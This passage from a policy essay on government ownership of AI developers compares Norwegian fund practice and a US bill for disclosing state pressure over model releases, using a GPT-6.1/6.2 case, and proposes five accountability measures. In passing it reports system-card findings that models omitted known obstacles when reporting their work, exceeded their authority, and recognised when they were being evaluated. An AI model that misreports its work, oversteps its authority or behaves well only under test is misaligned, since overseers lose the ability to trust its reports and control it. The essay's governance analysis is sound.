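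None of these accounts mentions a state investor. Suppose a government had owned part of OpenAI and had pressed its managers in September either to stop the model or to launch it on time. The table shows what the public would probably have learned about the government's role under three sets of rules.

| | NBIM's practice | Council on Ethics' old procedure | S. 4825 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the government intervened | At most, one more meeting in a yearly total or a short account of the dialogue | Only if the case led to a recommendation to exclude the company or put it under observation | Nothing if read literally; its position, if the yearly report covered its board representatives |
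| Its reasons | None required | Full reasons, if the Council made a recommendation | None required |
| The test results | None required | Those the Council relied on | None that were still secret and material |
| When | With the annual report | After the bank's decision and any sale of shares | Up to a year later |

There was no shareholder vote on the release, so NBIM's voting record and the commission's quarterly one would both have been silent.

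The Council's procedure looks much better in the table, but it would have produced a public record only if the dispute ended in a recommendation. If the government had persuaded OpenAI to shelve the model, the risk would have gone away and the Council would probably have closed the case, as it did with Caterpillar in 2024. The public learned of that closure only because the Council later reopened the case. A state owner could therefore prevent a dangerous release and leave no public record of it.

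Government pressure to launch a model is more worrying. If the government had persuaded OpenAI to launch in October, the company would have had no cancellation to announce, and reporters would have had no obvious reason to ask about one. OpenAI might have published the disappointing test results alongside the model, but not the conversation that led it to go ahead.

The events that followed show how hard this would be to detect. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On the same day, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's tests and risks. In the blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the card's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting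 their work".

OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 because of two faults, one of which was the way the model reported its work. The later finding may come from a different test, and GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1. But an outsider could reasonably wonder what standard OpenAI had set for release and, if a government had owned half of the company, whether that government had asked for a lower one. No vote could have shown whether it had, and the system card was not designed to show this.

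OpenAI had explained its September decision unusually frankly. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said. A government would find this harder to say. If it had supported a release, its real reason might have been that the model's benefits outweighed some remaining risk to people's lives. Experiments suggest that openness can reduce acceptance when lives are at stake, so officials would be tempted to write something vaguer. Publishing full reasons could make the decision more legitimate, in the sense that the government had earned the right to make it, but still lose the public's approval.

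### Possible repairs

The table lists five changes that could adapt Norway's methods to a state that owns AI companies. They are proposals by analogy, since the precedents all come from other fields and no government has combined them for an AI developer.

| Change | Gap it would close | Main cost | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI safety ownership policy, with stated triggers | Goals too broad to hold anyone to | Developers may train models to pass the chosen tests | Norway's rule on companies with at least 30% of their income from coal |
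| Written reasons for instructions to a board | Influence that never reaches a shareholder vote | Officials may switch to hints | The British Treasury's written case for its policy at Royal Bank of Scotland |
| Delayed or redacted publication | Evidence too sensitive to publish at once | The delay may outlast the decision's importance | The Council on Ethics' publication of recommendations after the fund had sold |
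| Closed review by a parliamentary committee | No elected body sees the full evidence | The public has to trust the members | Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines secret material in private |
| Outside auditor | Readers cannot check the owner's account | Experts who can judge the tests are scarce | The special inspector general for the American bank rescues |

A trigger is a fact that obliges the state owner to act or explain itself. For example, the policy might commit the government's representatives to opposing any model that does worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Anyone who knew the test results could then have predicted the government's position on GPT-6.1.

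But AI tests are less reliable than the attendance records NBIM uses to judge directors. The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, found that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in use. The policy should therefore treat a bad result as a reason to oppose a release, unless the government can explain why it should go ahead, without treating a good result as permission to release.

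Written reasons could be short. In the invented case where the government opposed GPT-6.1, a sufficient notice might read: "The fund's directors opposed an October release. In the developer's own tests, the model exceeded its authority more often than its predecessor, so rule 3 of our policy applied. We accepted that a delay would cost the fund money." Critics could dispute the test results, the rule or the trade-off, and criminals would learn nothing useful.

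A duty to publish reasons would have to cover phone calls and informal requests as well as formal instructions, or officials would stop writing things down. It should apply equally when the government presses for the release of an AI model, which is when officials will least want to explain themselves. The British precedent is only partial because the Treasury was defending a general policy of leaving the bank alone, and had to do so before a judge. Written reasons would be as useful under the Sanders bill only if it gave the courts a larger role.

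When publication is delayed, the date matters more than the length of the document. The government could publish the fact of an instruction and a short reason within 30 days, and more of the evidence after six months. The 30-day deadline is realistic, since the congressional panel that oversaw the bank rescues reported every 30 days. In the GPT-6.1 case, the public would have had the government's reason by 28 October, almost three weeks before OpenAI released the next model. Someone other than the state owner should have to approve any extension.

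Kalash suggests that governments that support an AI company should be able to have an independent party hold copies of its safety documents in escrow, partly to protect the public if the company fails. This would also preserve the evidence behind a decision, so that neither the company nor the government could alter it to look better before publication.

A closed committee could review information withheld from the public. It would need members from the opposition, the power to question commissioners and company directors, and access to the full test results. It would provide the forum that Bovens's definition requires and the Sanders bill lacks, and its members could impose consequences by changing the law or cutting the commission's budget. But members who discover something alarming may be unable to tell anyone why they are alarmed. The committee should at least be free to announce that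 it disagreed with a decision, even if it had to leave out the details.

An outside auditor would do a narrower job. It could confirm that a test took place, that the published reason matched the internal record, and that officials had disclosed every instruction they gave. It should not decide whether a release was wise, because the commissioners could then shift responsibility to another body. It should also report to the legislature, since an auditor the president can dismiss will struggle to criticise a decision the president wanted.

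If a government will not accept all five measures, written reasons should come first. Without them, the auditor would have no account to check, and the committee might never hear that the government had intervened. Closed review should come next because it is the only measure that shows the evidence to people who can take the power away. A government that adopted all five would recreate much of a regulator's procedure inside an investment fund, and it would often be simpler to regulate instead.
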